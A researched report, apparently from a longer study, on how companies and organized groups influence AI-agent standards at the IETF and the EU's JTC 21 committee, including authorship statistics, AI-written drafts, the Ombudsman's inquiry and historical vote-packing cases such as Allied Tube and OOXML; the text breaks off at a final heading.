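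The third session, on DMSC, was never meant to form a working group. Wang, who works for China Telecom, had earlier requested one in *Dynamic Multi-agents Secured Collaboration(DMSC)* (2026) to design a whole infrastructure, with ways to register agents, classify them and find the most suitable partner for a task. The IETF declined that request. Its more modest July agenda covered when a gateway is necessary and when it is merely convenient, and included safeguards against overlap with DAWN, agentproto and other groups. The news site Forkast reports that the session ended quietly.

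The DMSC presenters also had a deadline outside the IETF. *6G progress on Multi-Agent collaboration*, by Liang and Yu, who work for the equipment maker ZTE and for China Telecom, gives a timetable for 6G, the next generation of mobile networks. The mobile industry plans to decide in early 2027 whether its 6G specifications will refer to IETF agent protocols, and by the third quarter how they will do so. Companies that want a role for agent gateways in 6G therefore have a reason to advance drafts at the IETF now.

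### Did these companies act as a bloc?

These companies coordinated their proposals. Nine people from six companies requested the agentproto session. Employees of Huawei and China Telecom wrote drafts together, and the two companies ran a joint software project, *Agent Networking Infrastructure* (2026), the weekend before the meeting. Both groups were blocs in the sense of organizations that coordinate drafts. They coordinated openly, and the agentproto group included two American companies, three Chinese ones and a Finnish one.

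There is no similar evidence that they coordinated their votes. The minutes give only totals, but these rule out the companies' employees all voting together for the proposed scope. The five companies that supplied presenters had 76 people in the room, about a fifth of the total. Even if all 38 votes for the scope came from them, half of these employees did not vote for it. At least 78 of the 154 votes for a working group must also have come from people who did not list any of the five companies as their employer.

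Cisco's employees disagreed in public. Jennings and Suresh Krishnan helped present the proposal, but their colleague Richard Barnes suggested that applications, not a protocol, should handle the problem. Another colleague, Eliot Lear, warned that frameworks are risky and recalled one that arguably nobody had ever deployed. Counting Bisht, who also objected, three Cisco employees questioned parts of the plan, so the company's 18 attendees can't all be counted as supporters.

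The companies did have an advantage in choosing the subject. They wrote the first charter, and the objectors spent most of two hours discussing changes to it. If the IETF forms a group, it will probably work on a problem that these companies selected, even if its solution differs from theirs. Consumers International had one person at agentproto. To raise a different problem, a consumer organization or a safety researcher would have had to recruit co-authors, write drafts and request a session months earlier.

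### Authorship over two decades

A few large employers were prominent at the IETF long before anyone proposed standards for agents. The most detailed evidence is in *The Web We Weave* (2022), by Khare, Karan and colleagues. Bucknall and colleagues cite a figure for the top tenth of contributors that originally comes from this paper and is easy to misread.

The researchers collected 2.1 million emails from public IETF mailing lists from 2000 to 2019. They linked two people if one had replied to the other within a five-year period. They calculated how often each person lay on the shortest chain of links between two others, a measure called betweenness centrality. If Ana and Ben have both exchanged emails with Chloe but never with each other, Chloe connects them and her score rises. They called the 10% of participants with the highest scores the "most influential". These people wrote 32% to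 42% of all Internet-Drafts each year from 2010 to 2019.

This figure measures the share of drafts of every kind, including the many that no group adopted, not the share of RFCs, the IETF's finished documents. The top tenth is a tenth of the people on the mailing lists, many of whom never write a draft. The figure therefore shows that the best-connected people write far more than their share, but not how unevenly the work is divided among authors.

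Khare and colleagues also identified the 915 best-connected draft authors of 2015 to 2019, this time using links between co-authors. About 28% of them (253) worked for Cisco, Huawei, Ericsson or Juniper. Competitors often wrote together, and the number of drafts with authors from more than one organization rose from 772 in 2000–2004 to 3,083 in 2015–2019. A joint agent proposal by competitors such as Huawei and Cisco is therefore weak evidence of anything beyond normal IETF practice.

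Over the same period, the community became less dependent on its best-connected members. In 2000–2004, removing the top 5% would have cut the largest connected group of participants by more than half. By 2015–2019, the same cut would have required removing about 15%. But newcomers needed more and more years of participation to reach the top tenth, and those who reached it typically stayed there for six or seven years.

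A company's number of drafts is a poor measure of its influence because working groups adopt only about a fifth of drafts. Khare and colleagues built a statistical model of adoption using 11,632 drafts. Drafts with an author from Cisco, AT&T or Juniper were more likely to be adopted, and those with an author from China Mobile were less likely. Huawei was not among the employers with a statistically significant association. Drafts by well-connected authors were also more likely to be adopted.

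These are only weak correlations. Given one adopted draft and one rejected draft, the best version of the model would pick the adopted one about 74% of the time, against 50% for guessing. China Mobile's authors may have been newer to the IETF or have chosen less popular topics. The data also stop in 2019, before the current wave of agent drafts. Still, the correlations are a reason not to assume that companies with many agent drafts will get many agent standards.

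Later data show that participation has gradually shifted from North American organizations towards Europe and Asia. *Two decades of IETF affiliations* (Zhang, McQuistin and colleagues, 2025) covers 73,764 people and 6,940 organizations from 2001 to 2023. The number of individuals and the amount of activity fell, while inequality between organizations stayed very roughly the same, according to slides by Zhang and colleagues. They could identify an employer for only 41% of the people, so small organizations and independent participants may be undercounted. The prominence of Huawei and the Chinese operators in agent work continues a shift that began well before work on agents did.

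Adoption by a working group seems to be the decisive step for a draft, and some apparent differences between regions change once the analysis accounts for it. Marcelo Santos of Brazil's Federal Institute of Sertão Pernambucano, who studies what happens to drafts over time, presents this as a preliminary result in work described in the agenda of a July research session (IETF, 2026).

### Drafts written with AI

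Draft counts are becoming less informative because AI has made drafts easy to write. If ten engineers at one company each spend a month on a draft, and one person elsewhere generates ten drafts in a week, each side has half of the drafts, although the company has ten times as many people working on them. Counting distinct authors would correct this, but would still count an expert the same as someone who barely understands the text. Counting adopted drafts is safer, because a working group has to agree to take each one on.

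In *Artificial Intelligence in Standards Participation*, Mark Nottingham, who works for Cloudflare and sits on the Internet Architecture Board, told the IETF's research group on standard-setting in July that AI-generated drafts are flooding working groups. He said that some participants send long AI-assisted messages and that a few appear to be partly or fully autonomous bots. A carefully written draft used to be a sign that its author was serious. Now expert reviewers, the IETF's scarcest resource, have to spend time finding out whether the author is serious.

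At the same session, Jaime Jiménez of Ericsson reported more limited signs of AI. His study, *Measuring AI authorship of IETF drafts* (Jiménez, 2026), covered 1,473 drafts from January to April 2026. His program calculates statistics such as average word length and the density of filler words from an excerpt of each draft. Four language models then read the excerpt and the statistics, rate the writing for qualities such as uniformity, depth and originality, and produce a combined score. He found that machine-like style was limited and did not seem to be growing.

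The DMSC drafts had the highest median score, 56% across 14 drafts, followed by the network management group at 38%. A group on a compact data format had 12%. The DMSC score does not mean that AI wrote 56% of the text or of the drafts. Jiménez attributes the ranking to subject matter, since abstract writing about frameworks scores higher than descriptions of exact byte layouts. The program also tends to flag English by non-native speakers, whether or not they used AI. This could have raised the DMSC score, because many of the group's identifiable authors work for Chinese organizations.

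Nottingham and Jiménez may both be right, because people can use AI to produce more drafts and still edit out the obvious signs. According to the IETF, people submitted 3,274 drafts in 2025. If the 1,473 drafts that Jiménez collected in four months were all new, submissions were running about a third above the 2025 rate. The increase would not show that AI was the cause, since agents and AI were also popular new subjects to write about.

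AI could also widen participation. Nottingham points out that it can translate contributions, summarize long debates and help busy people prepare. An engineer at a small company or nonprofit might benefit more from this than a Huawei employee who already has colleagues to help. But the same tools let a large company produce even more drafts, so the net effect on concentration is unclear.

IETF participants have discussed requiring authors to disclose their use of AI. In February 2026, one suggested on a mailing list that drafts name the models used to write them. Nottingham asks whether the IETF could enforce such a rule, and raises the alternative of giving drafts little weight until a group has agreed on which use cases to address. This would also reduce the advantage of companies that arrive with many finished proposals.

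Some of the records researchers would use to count participation are also now written with AI. Orie Steele, a co-chair of agentproto, used Anthropic's Claude to compile the session's draft minutes from human notes, the chat log and the slides. According to the minutes, speakers' names and affiliations are provisional and should be checked against the recording and the attendance list.

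## Who writes the European standards for the AI Act?

A committee called JTC 21 writes the European standards for the AI Act. It does not publish a list of its members. *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 study by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, found that 55% of the members it identified were company employees or consultants. But in an internal survey launched two months later, civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half. The two counts may differ mainly in how they treat consultants.

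### How the committee works

CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 in June 2021. Each national delegation takes its position from a "mirror committee", the AI committee of its national standards body. Organizations join a mirror committee by paying the national body a membership fee.

Experts in five working groups write the texts, representing themselves and their employers rather than their countries. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) publishes for a JTC 21 task group, lists the working groups' projects.

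| Working group | Main drafts, late 2025 |
|---|---|
| 1. Strategic advisory group | An overview of how the standards fit together |
| 2. Operational aspects | Risk management, quality management, conformity assessment |
| 3. Engineering aspects | Datasets, bias, computer vision, language processing |
| 4. Foundational and societal aspects | Logging, transparency and human oversight; accuracy and robustness |
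| 5. Cybersecurity aspects | Cybersecurity of AI systems |

Four organizations have a right to take part but no vote. They represent consumers (ANEC), workers (ETUC), small businesses (SBS) and the environment (ECOS), and the EU helps fund them. Other nonprofits also attend. SaferAI, which works on AI risks, came to the November 2025 plenary as part of national delegations, according to ETUC's December newsletter. Joining a national delegation can give a nonprofit a say in how that country votes.

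Few of these documents mention agents, but they cover AI systems in general, which include agents. The draft on logging, transparency and human oversight is mainly for organizations that put AI systems on the market, in any sector. The AI Act treats many uses of AI in employment as high-risk, so a company selling an agent that sorts job applications could use the finished standard to show that it complies with the law. The agent that books a trip to Lisbon would probably not be high-risk, so its maker could ignore the standard. SC 42, JTC 21's international counterpart, does plan to add terms for agents to its basic standard on AI concepts.

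### Counting the members

Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21". It added people whom other users' posts clearly described as involved, and a few more from sources such as conference profiles, for a total of 143 names.

| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
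| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

The largest technology companies supplied only about a tenth of the sample, despite the study's subtitle, "How Big Tech sets its own AI standards". The researchers found four current employees each from Microsoft, IBM and Huawei, two from Amazon and at least one from Google. More than half of the company representatives came from European firms, most of which had only one person on the committee. These proportions could change if consultants were counted by client, but consultants do not have to disclose who is paying them.

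The sample is incomplete. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) puts the number of registered experts at more than 200. If there were exactly 200, the study missed 57. Companies and consultancies would then make up 39% of the committee if none of the missing experts worked for them, and 68% if all of them did. The researchers also could not confirm every person's membership. Some kinds of members may well be more likely than others to mention JTC 21 online, although the researchers saw no reason to expect this. A consultant who sells advice on the AI Act, for example, has more to gain from advertising a seat on the committee than a civil servant does.

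Still, the Commission acknowledged at the time that industry supplied most of the participants, and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. It added that civil society had clearly more experts on this committee than on the committees for other safety laws.

A year later the European Commission cited the internal survey, which JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness had launched in March 2025. The Commission did not give the number of replies or a breakdown, and the full results are on a platform that only committee members and some officials can use. The survey and the study could both be roughly right, because the survey may have counted self-employed consultants as independents rather than as industry. If the study had counted none of its 24 consultants as industry, companies would make up 38% of its sample. The two counts can't settle whether industry has a majority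 on JTC 21, but both are compatible with companies being the largest single group.

### One employer in several delegations

The few national bodies that publish their members' names give firmer figures. Corporate Europe Observatory found that companies made up more than half of the French AI committee, researchers 18%, and civil society 4%. The British committee, which still takes part in European standardization after Brexit, had 89 members, two of them from civil society. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 members came from industry, and the list included more branches of the electronics company Philips than civil society organizations.

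Microsoft, Amazon, Huawei and IBM sat on both the French and the British committees. This gives a company several chances to shape the votes, but each national committee has to agree on its position, so no member can decide the vote alone. Microsoft employees also regularly headed at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. The rules required them to present the agreed national position, but one expert told the researchers that a head of delegation could still influence others through the tone of an abstention or a well-timed question.

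The best evidence of a bloc comes from interviews. An anonymous expert described people from seven countries raising their hands to make very similar points. All seven turned out to have the same line manager. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organization BEUC, also saw an expert defend a comment by someone from another country who worked for the same company. Employees who coordinate like this are a bloc, even if each was properly appointed. But these are recollections, and the interviewees did not say how often such coordination happened or whether it changed a text. Outsiders cannot check the minutes, because the committee keeps them confidential.

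In the one dispute with a known outcome, the large companies seem to have lost. According to an expert who sat on both JTC 21 and SC 42, American technology companies pushed for the European committee to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard on managing AI. A Microsoft employee had edited that standard and was also JTC 21's editor for the subject. The Commission judged the standard unsuitable because it deals with risks to the organization that uses AI, whereas the AI Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. JTC 21 wrote a separate standard on quality management, and the working group unanimously agreed on the text in October 2025. SBS, the small-business organization, was the convenor.

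The companies lost only in part, because the committee went through the international standard line by line and kept what it could. The argument also delayed the work by more than a year. Some interviewees suspected, without offering evidence of intent, that large companies welcomed such delays because they preferred to work at ISO, where there are fewer critics. More than a third of the standards under way at JTC 21 closely resembled international ones, so the people who wrote the international texts had a head start in any case.

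### Teams and lone experts

A large company can divide the work among several people. For her doctoral thesis, *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, Gornet (2025) interviewed JTC 21 experts and found that those from large companies tended to work in teams. Academics and civil society experts struggled to find time and money for the work, and many were frustrated.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) had reported similar problems two years earlier. Most of the experts the British research institute interviewed saw prohibitive barriers to civil society participation, including the time required, the complexity and secrecy of the process, and industry's dominance. The institute interviewed few people, partly because experts whose names were not public were hard to find. Most participants in its workshop for civil society groups knew too little about European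 standards or AI to feel confident contributing much.

The confidentiality rules also slow newcomers. An expert from a nonprofit told Corporate Europe Observatory that getting access to the documents took nine months, and that some colleagues on the committee had 20 years of experience. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC said that collecting her members' feedback while attending meetings was a full-time job.

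Counting members can understate the advantage of large companies. If a company assigns four full-time employees to human oversight and a university lecturer has half a day a week for the same subject, the company has four times as many members but 40 times as many working hours. Counting members can also overstate the advantage, because many members of every kind do very little. An official on one national committee estimated that about 20 people followed the work and at most five wrote text. The few civil society experts who took an active part told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were improving the protection of fundamental rights.

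Technical specialists struggled too, and Gornet found that the AI Act's emphasis on ethics and fundamental rights confused many of them. Earlier European product standards covered matters that engineers can test, such as how flammable a toy is, but there is no comparable test for how much risk to someone's rights is acceptable. Gornet argues that standards bodies avoid deciding such questions by keeping their texts general, and warned that the main standard on trustworthy AI might largely repeat existing principles and legal requirements. Including more lawyers and civil society experts might make such decisions better informed, but a committee could still prefer vague wording that every side can accept.

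### Six drafts for a small group

The Commission had expected the standards by August 2025, but in April of that year CEN and CENELEC told Euronews (2025) that the work would extend into 2026. On 30 September 2025 their technical boards, which oversee all standards projects, postponed new JTC 21 projects that the Commission had not requested. Two weeks later the boards approved what they called an exceptional package of measures, meant to have the main standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

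The boards asked JTC 21 to have a small group of experts who were already active in the committee finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive the drafts "for information and final comments", according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. *Speed vs Safety* (2025), by the law firm CMS, says the drafts dealt with trustworthiness, datasets and bias, so they probably included the draft on logging, transparency and human oversight, which is part of the trustworthiness standards.

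A European standard normally goes through a public Enquiry, in which national bodies vote and anyone in a member country may comment, and then a Formal Vote on the final text. The boards also decided that a standard with a positive Enquiry result can skip the Formal Vote and go straight to publication. If that happens, CEN and CENELEC will deal with the comments in the next version. A consumer group might point out during the Enquiry that a draft lets a company count an unread log as human oversight, and then see the standard published with the same wording. The Commission could refuse to give that standard legal effect, but the group would lose its chance to persuade national bodies before a Formal Vote.

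Companies need time to prepare for the law, and without standards each has to work out for itself what "appropriate" accuracy or oversight means. This is hardest for small firms that can't afford a compliance department. More meetings of the same kind also seemed unlikely to end the delays. At the November plenary, Commission officials blamed them largely on a shortage of technical expertise. According to a 2025 presentation in the document register of the Council of the EU, the standards were the first of their kind and many of the experts were new to drafting. The working group on risk management alone had more than 400 requests to reconsider earlier decisions.

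The leaders of several AI standards projects objected within days. MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025) reports that they thought handpicked drafting groups violated the two bodies' own rules and the core principles of standardization. According to CMS, some drafters warned of serious harm to the process. CEN and CENELEC replied that they had consulted the four public-interest and small-business organizations and that the Enquiry remained open to everyone. ETUC reported that JTC 21's chair then drew up a plan to carry out the decision while taking the experts' concerns into account.

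The small drafting group could increase or reduce large companies' influence. Choosing people who are already active favours those whose employers pay for their time, and Gornet's interviews suggest that many of them work for large companies. A small group also has fewer people to notice a one-sided clause. But a company can't fill a small group with colleagues from seven delegations, and some of the most active members come from civil society. To judge the result, one would need to know who joined the group and compare its texts with the earlier drafts.

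Progress remained uneven after the decision. By December the two trustworthiness drafts were moving much faster, and ETUC expected them to reach the Enquiry in January and February 2026, but the dataset project was still asking for contributions. The Commission had found so many problems in the cybersecurity draft that the drafters began a comprehensive rewrite. Officials now planned to check every requested standard before its Enquiry, which could catch some of the mistakes a faster process lets through.

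### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory filed a complaint against the Commission with the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, open the committee's minutes and working documents to the public, and ensure a better balance of interests. It proposed rules like those for the expert groups that advise the Commission. Teresa Anjinho, the Ombudsman, opened inquiry 1974/2025/MIK on 26 September.

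Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice strengthened the complaint. In 2016 the Court held that the Commission must subject the standards bodies' work to "detailed monitoring". In 2024 it held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them. Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, noted in her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Commission had told the campaigners it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how. She found this hard to reconcile with the case law and asked the Commission 13 questions.

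In its February 2026 reply, the European Commission accepted that it had to monitor the process in detail. It had registered seven officials as observers at JTC 21, five of them from the unit that supervises the AI Act. They explained the law and commented on drafts but did not write them. About a dozen officials had reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, and the Commission said it would assess the finished standards itself rather than rely on outside consultants.

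The Commission resisted most of the demands for openness. It argued that the 2024 judgment did not cover drafts and minutes, because a standard becomes part of EU law only when its reference is published in the Official Journal, and this had not yet happened for any AI Act standard. It also argued that disclosing these documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. It rejected the expert-group rules because they require experts to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude the companies that make AI systems. This is a good argument against copying all the rules, but it does not justify letting experts keep their commercial interests secret.

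In April 2026, Anjinho wrote in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that the reply had clarified the Commission's monitoring and its efforts to include more groups, but that important questions about transparency remained. She asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to require more openness from the standards bodies. She also pointed out that the Court had not decided whether the public interest might require disclosing minutes and lists of participants.

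The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to her summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to increase civil society participation. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means it had to make the standards bodies more open, and added several suggestions. Two days later, her office announced the outcome under the headline *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

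The finding concerns how the Commission supervised the process. It does not clear CEN and CENELEC, which are private bodies, of the objections to their drafting group, or settle whether companies dominate JTC 21. A regulator can properly supervise a committee whose members mostly come from one industry. The finding also does not show that the standards will protect people, because the Commission still has to assess each finished text.

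Publishing the committee's existing membership list would not settle the dispute over numbers either. The Commission says the list gives each expert's national standards body but not their employer. Someone would first have to collect the names of the employers and the consultants' clients.

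## How does an organized group win in an open committee?

An organized group usually gains its influence before anyone votes. It writes the first draft, sends the same people to every meeting, supplies the chair and settles its position with allies beforehand. Some groups have also recruited voters, but this is easier to detect. One famous case led to a lawsuit and another to an annulled national vote. Most of the evidence comes from older standards for the internet and mobile phones, because agent standards are too new to have been studied much.

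### Writing the first draft

A group that writes the first draft can set the subject of discussion, as the agentproto companies did, but only if people read the draft. In the early 2000s the IETF received about 80 new or revised drafts a week, averaging 23 pages each, and few participants could have read them all.

Khare and colleagues found that well-connected authors get more of their drafts adopted, but this could be because they attract more readers or because they write better drafts. *What's in a (Missing) Name?* (Simcoe and Waguespack, 2009) used an administrative accident to separate the two explanations. The IETF announced each new draft in an email that listed the authors. Between 2000 and 2003, clerks often replaced some of the names with "et al." when they were short of time, mostly just before meetings. Their workload had nothing to do with how good an author was, so the missing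 names worked much like an experiment. Anyone who opened the draft could still see the full list on its front page.

The researchers compared authors who had chaired an IETF working group with authors who had not. Their main sample was 3,719 drafts that individuals had submitted on their own behalf, about 7% of which became RFCs. When the announcement showed a chair's name, the publication rate was 10 percentage points higher than the 5.5% for drafts without one. When "et al." hid the chair's name, that advantage shrank by 6.6 points. The researchers had already subtracted the drop for drafts whose hidden names belonged to people who had never been chairs, because drafts announced in the rush did worse in general. The published version of the study, *Status, Quality, and Attention*, attributes up to three quarters of the gap to names, compared with two thirds in the working paper.

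The result depends heavily on only 127 drafts in which a chair's name was hidden. Once the researchers accounted for how many RFCs the authors had already published, hiding a chair's name had almost no effect, while hiding the name of someone with a strong publication record still mattered. Readers therefore seem to have responded to well-known names in general rather than to the title of chair. Drafts that showed a chair's name were also mentioned on more mailing lists, which suggests that the names helped by attracting attention.

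Hiding names made no difference in a second sample of 1,326 drafts that working groups had already adopted. About 47% of these became RFCs, regardless of whom the announcement named. A company could therefore gain from recruiting a well-known co-author for its agent proposal, but mainly before a working group adopts the draft.

### Attending every meeting

Becoming a known name takes years of meetings. *Acceptance of Chinese latecomers' technological contributions in international ICT standardization* (Schott and Schaefer, 2023) studied proposals to the Third Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), which writes mobile network standards. Proposals from Chinese newcomers were significantly less likely to succeed than those from established companies in industrialized countries. Experience was closely associated with success, and it helped Chinese and other organizations about equally. Schott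 and Schaefer concluded that newcomers who gain experience at the same pace as everyone else may never catch up.

Experienced participants are also more likely to get official posts. *Competition for Leadership Positions in Standards Development Organizations* (Baron and Kanevskaia, 2021) uses 310,685 attendance records from 3GPP and the IETF, going back to the 1990s. Between 2014 and 2017, the average chair of an IETF working group had been to about 33 IETF meetings, compared with 11 for the average attendee. The IETF meets three times a year, so 33 meetings take 11 years. Each additional meeting attended in the previous year roughly tripled the odds of becoming a chair, after controlling for earlier attendance, publications and emails to the group. This could partly be because people who expect to become chairs make sure to attend.

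A large company can pay the same engineer to attend for a decade, far longer than a two-year grant can support a university researcher. It can also hire someone who already has the experience. Zhang and colleagues found that people who changed employer were briefly more active at the IETF afterwards. Changing employer also raised the chance that an RFC would be published, although publication took longer. The new employer may have given them more time for the work, or hired them because they were about to do more of it.

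### Holding the chair

Besides judging consensus, a working group's chair runs its meetings and helps decide which contributions the group takes up. Chairs are supposed to be neutral, but most still work for a company with an interest in the result. Cisco, Ericsson, Huawei, Nokia and Qualcomm, the top five employers by attendance in Baron and Kanevskaia's ranking, supplied a much larger share of the chairs than of the attendees.

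| 2014–2017 | 3GPP | IETF |
|---|---|---|
| Top five companies' share of attendees | 25% | 15% |
| Top five companies' share of chairs | 45% | 32% |
| Top 20 organizations' share of attendees | 52% | 20% |
| Top 20 organizations' share of chairs | 82% | 37% |

Much of the difference arises because the people these companies send have attended more meetings and written more RFCs. Baron and Kanevskaia tested whether the employer itself also mattered by comparing each new chair with the other people who could have taken the post. They report that employees of the top five companies still had an advantage at the IETF but not at 3GPP.

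This is surprising, because IETF participants are meant to act as individuals, while 3GPP participants openly represent companies. But 3GPP has rules to balance company influence. Members elect chairs by secret ballot, and a chair and vice-chair normally can't come from the same company or region. At the IETF, senior officials called area directors appoint chairs without any such rule. The researchers suggest that balancing known interests may work better than asking people to set their interests aside.

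The estimates support this only weakly. With experience held constant, an IETF participant from a top-five company had about 1.7 times the odds of being appointed as someone from the other 15 organizations in the top 20, but only about 1.1 times the odds of someone from a smaller company. At 3GPP the corresponding figures were about 1.4 and 2.1. The coefficients behind the 3GPP figures are not statistically significant, but that sample had only 110 appointments, compared with 585 at the IETF, and may have been too small to detect an advantage. Qualcomm, one of the top five, helps sponsor Baron's research centre.

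A group that wins a committee post can also misuse it. The best-known case comes from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers in 1971. McDonnell & Miller made a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low, and one of its executives was vice-chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted the society's boiler code. With advice from the subcommittee's chairman, the company wrote to the society asking whether a type of cut-off with a time delay met the code. The chairman then drafted the society's unfavourable reply, so two people settled the matter through a routine letter, without a committee vote. The company's salespeople used the reply to persuade customers that a competing device from a small firm called Hydrolevel was unsafe. In 1982 the US Supreme Court held the society itself liable under antitrust law.

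Other complaints have been less successful. TruePosition, which made phone-location technology, sued Ericsson and others over the conduct of 3GPP chairs, but 3GPP's own governing bodies found that the chairs had followed procedure. The IETF's appeal bodies have also considered several complaints about chairs and found no conflict of interest arising from the chairs' employers.

A chair can favour organized groups without favouring an employer. According to RCR Wireless' *Linking 3GPP activities to influence and patents*, some 3GPP chairs have given priority to proposals submitted jointly by several companies, which forces participants to work together. This saves time in a crowded meeting, but a lone expert has to find corporate partners before the group will look at their proposal.

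### Agreeing positions beforehand

Companies often meet in industry consortia before the formal committee. If members of the same consortium later support each other, the consortium may have brought them together, or they may have joined it because they already agreed. In *Competing Through Cooperation*, Leiponen (2008) tried to separate these explanations at 3GPP by studying a merger of consortia and the arrival of Asian firms, both of which changed companies' contacts. A merger, for example, gives a company new contacts that it did not choose individually.

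Taking part in consortia led companies to contribute more to new 3GPP specifications. The contacts they made there also helped them with change requests, which are proposals to amend a specification already under way. In an earlier version of the study, Leiponen wrote that a company first becomes central to the technical committees and then uses change requests to influence the outcome further. A change request may correct a spelling mistake or alter a critical feature, so outsiders have to read many of them to find the ones that matter.

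Consortia can also affect what companies invent. Delcamp and Leiponen (2012), in *Innovating Standards Through Informal Consortia*, examined 32 wireless consortia from 2000 to 2005. Companies that had met in these consortia were more likely to cite each other's patents in later patents essential to UMTS, a third-generation mobile standard. By the time such companies propose a text, their products may already be compatible. Companies can also support a committee as a favour to partners. Bar and Leiponen (2014), in *Committee Composition and Networking in Standard Setting*, found that companies' ties influenced which committees they supported, and argued that companies contribute partly to improve their position among their peers. A long list of supporters may therefore overstate how many companies strongly want the standard.

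None of this is necessarily improper. Competitors who agree on a text beforehand may have already dealt with objections that would otherwise take months of meetings. But this makes it harder for people who were not in the earlier discussions, because they first see the text after several large companies have settled on it. Leiponen advised policymakers to keep consortia open to everyone and their fees affordable for small firms.

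At ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, companies have to agree on a position at home, because only national bodies vote. Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli surveyed American and European companies about this for their book *The New Global Rulers* (2011). European companies tended to hear about new proposals earlier and have more success getting their concerns addressed. Büthe and Mattli attribute this to each European country having a single national standards body that passes information down to companies and their views back up, while the United States has hundreds of competing standards organizations. Even a large, technically strong American company could arrive too late. These were companies' own accounts of their influence, though, and European countries together also have many more votes than the United States.

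Some American politicians have accused Chinese companies of a stricter form of coordination. They allege that Chinese representatives in wireless standards bodies vote together for the outcome their government prefers because they expect punishment if they don't, according to ITIF (2021), a technology policy think tank in Washington. Shared votes alone would not prove this, since companies that sell similar equipment in the same market may want the same standard. Better evidence would be votes against a company's own commercial interests, or instructions from officials. The low success rate that Schott and Schaefer found suggests that Chinese newcomers could not simply push their proposals through 3GPP.

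### Recruiting voters

In 1980 a group of steel companies won a vote by filling the meeting with their supporters. The meeting was held by the National Fire Protection Association, which publishes the US National Electrical Code. Many state and local governments adopt the code as law. The association's members were voting on whether the 1981 edition should allow plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires. Indian Head, a plastic conduit maker, had proposed the change, and one of the association's expert panels had already approved it.

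Allied Tube, the largest American producer of steel conduit, and other steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal. Allied recruited 155 of them, including employees of divisions that sold no electrical products and the wife of a sales director. The companies spent more than $100,000 on the recruits' membership and attendance. Group leaders told the recruits where to sit and directed their votes with walkie-talkies and hand signals. None of the recruits spoke in the debate. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. Without the recruits, it would have passed by 390 to 164, assuming all 230 voted.

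The association's board rejected Indian Head's appeal, finding that the steel companies had circumvented the rules but not broken them. Indian Head then sued under antitrust law, and a jury awarded it $3.8 million, which the law triples. Allied argued that because governments adopt the code, its campaign was a form of lobbying, which US antitrust law protects. The Supreme Court disagreed in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988). Companies may argue hard for their side in a private standards body, but they are not protected when they have a financial interest and use their votes to shut out a competitor.

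The association allowed plastic conduit in buildings of fewer than three storeys in its 1984 edition and in all buildings in 1987. The steel companies therefore delayed their competitor by three to six years, and the Supreme Court ruled only after the delay was over. The association now requires 180 days of membership before a person can vote at its technical meeting, which makes last-minute recruitment harder but does not stop a group that plans ahead.

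Microsoft faced a harder task with OOXML, the file format behind Word and other Office documents, because approval depended on dozens of national bodies. Ecma International, an industry standards organization, submitted the roughly 6,000-page text to ISO and the IEC for fast-track approval. OOXML's rival, OpenDocument, was already an international standard and had the support of IBM and Sun. Both sides lobbied national committees because governments were beginning to ask for open formats when they bought software, which put a lot of business at stake.

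The most notorious vote was in Sweden in August 2007. More than 20 companies, most of them Microsoft partners, joined the Swedish committee shortly before it met, paid the fee and helped it vote in favour. A Microsoft employee had suggested to partners that they would get marketing support for taking part. Microsoft acknowledged the message and called it a mistake. The Swedish standards institute annulled the vote a few days later, but only because one participant had voted more than once, since the rules allowed companies to join at the last minute.

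OOXML failed its first international ballot and passed the second after some countries changed their votes.

| | Required | September 2007 | March 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participating members in favour | At least 67% | 53% | 75% |
| All votes against | At most 25% | 26% | 14% |

In between, Ecma proposed answers to the national bodies' thousands of comments. Delegates met in Geneva for five days in February 2008, but had time to discuss only a minority of the answers and decided most of the others in a single written ballot. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed against the final approval, but the governing boards of ISO and the IEC rejected the appeals. The failed ballot led to changes in the text. But Sweden's was the only vote overturned, and the outcome might have been the same without any recruits.

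The campaign also hampered the later work of the subcommittee on document formats. Several countries had become participating members around the time of the ballot, and many of them then ignored the subcommittee's other work. Some later ballots failed because too few participating members voted.

It is harder to win by packing a meeting at the IETF, which decides by rough consensus. Pete Resnick, a former IETF area director, explains in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (2014) that a proposal with a hundred people in favour and five against may still lack rough consensus if the five have raised a technical problem that nobody has answered. Recruits who cannot discuss the technology are therefore of little use, although the chair still decides whether an objection has been answered.

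### Power, expertise or greater stakes?

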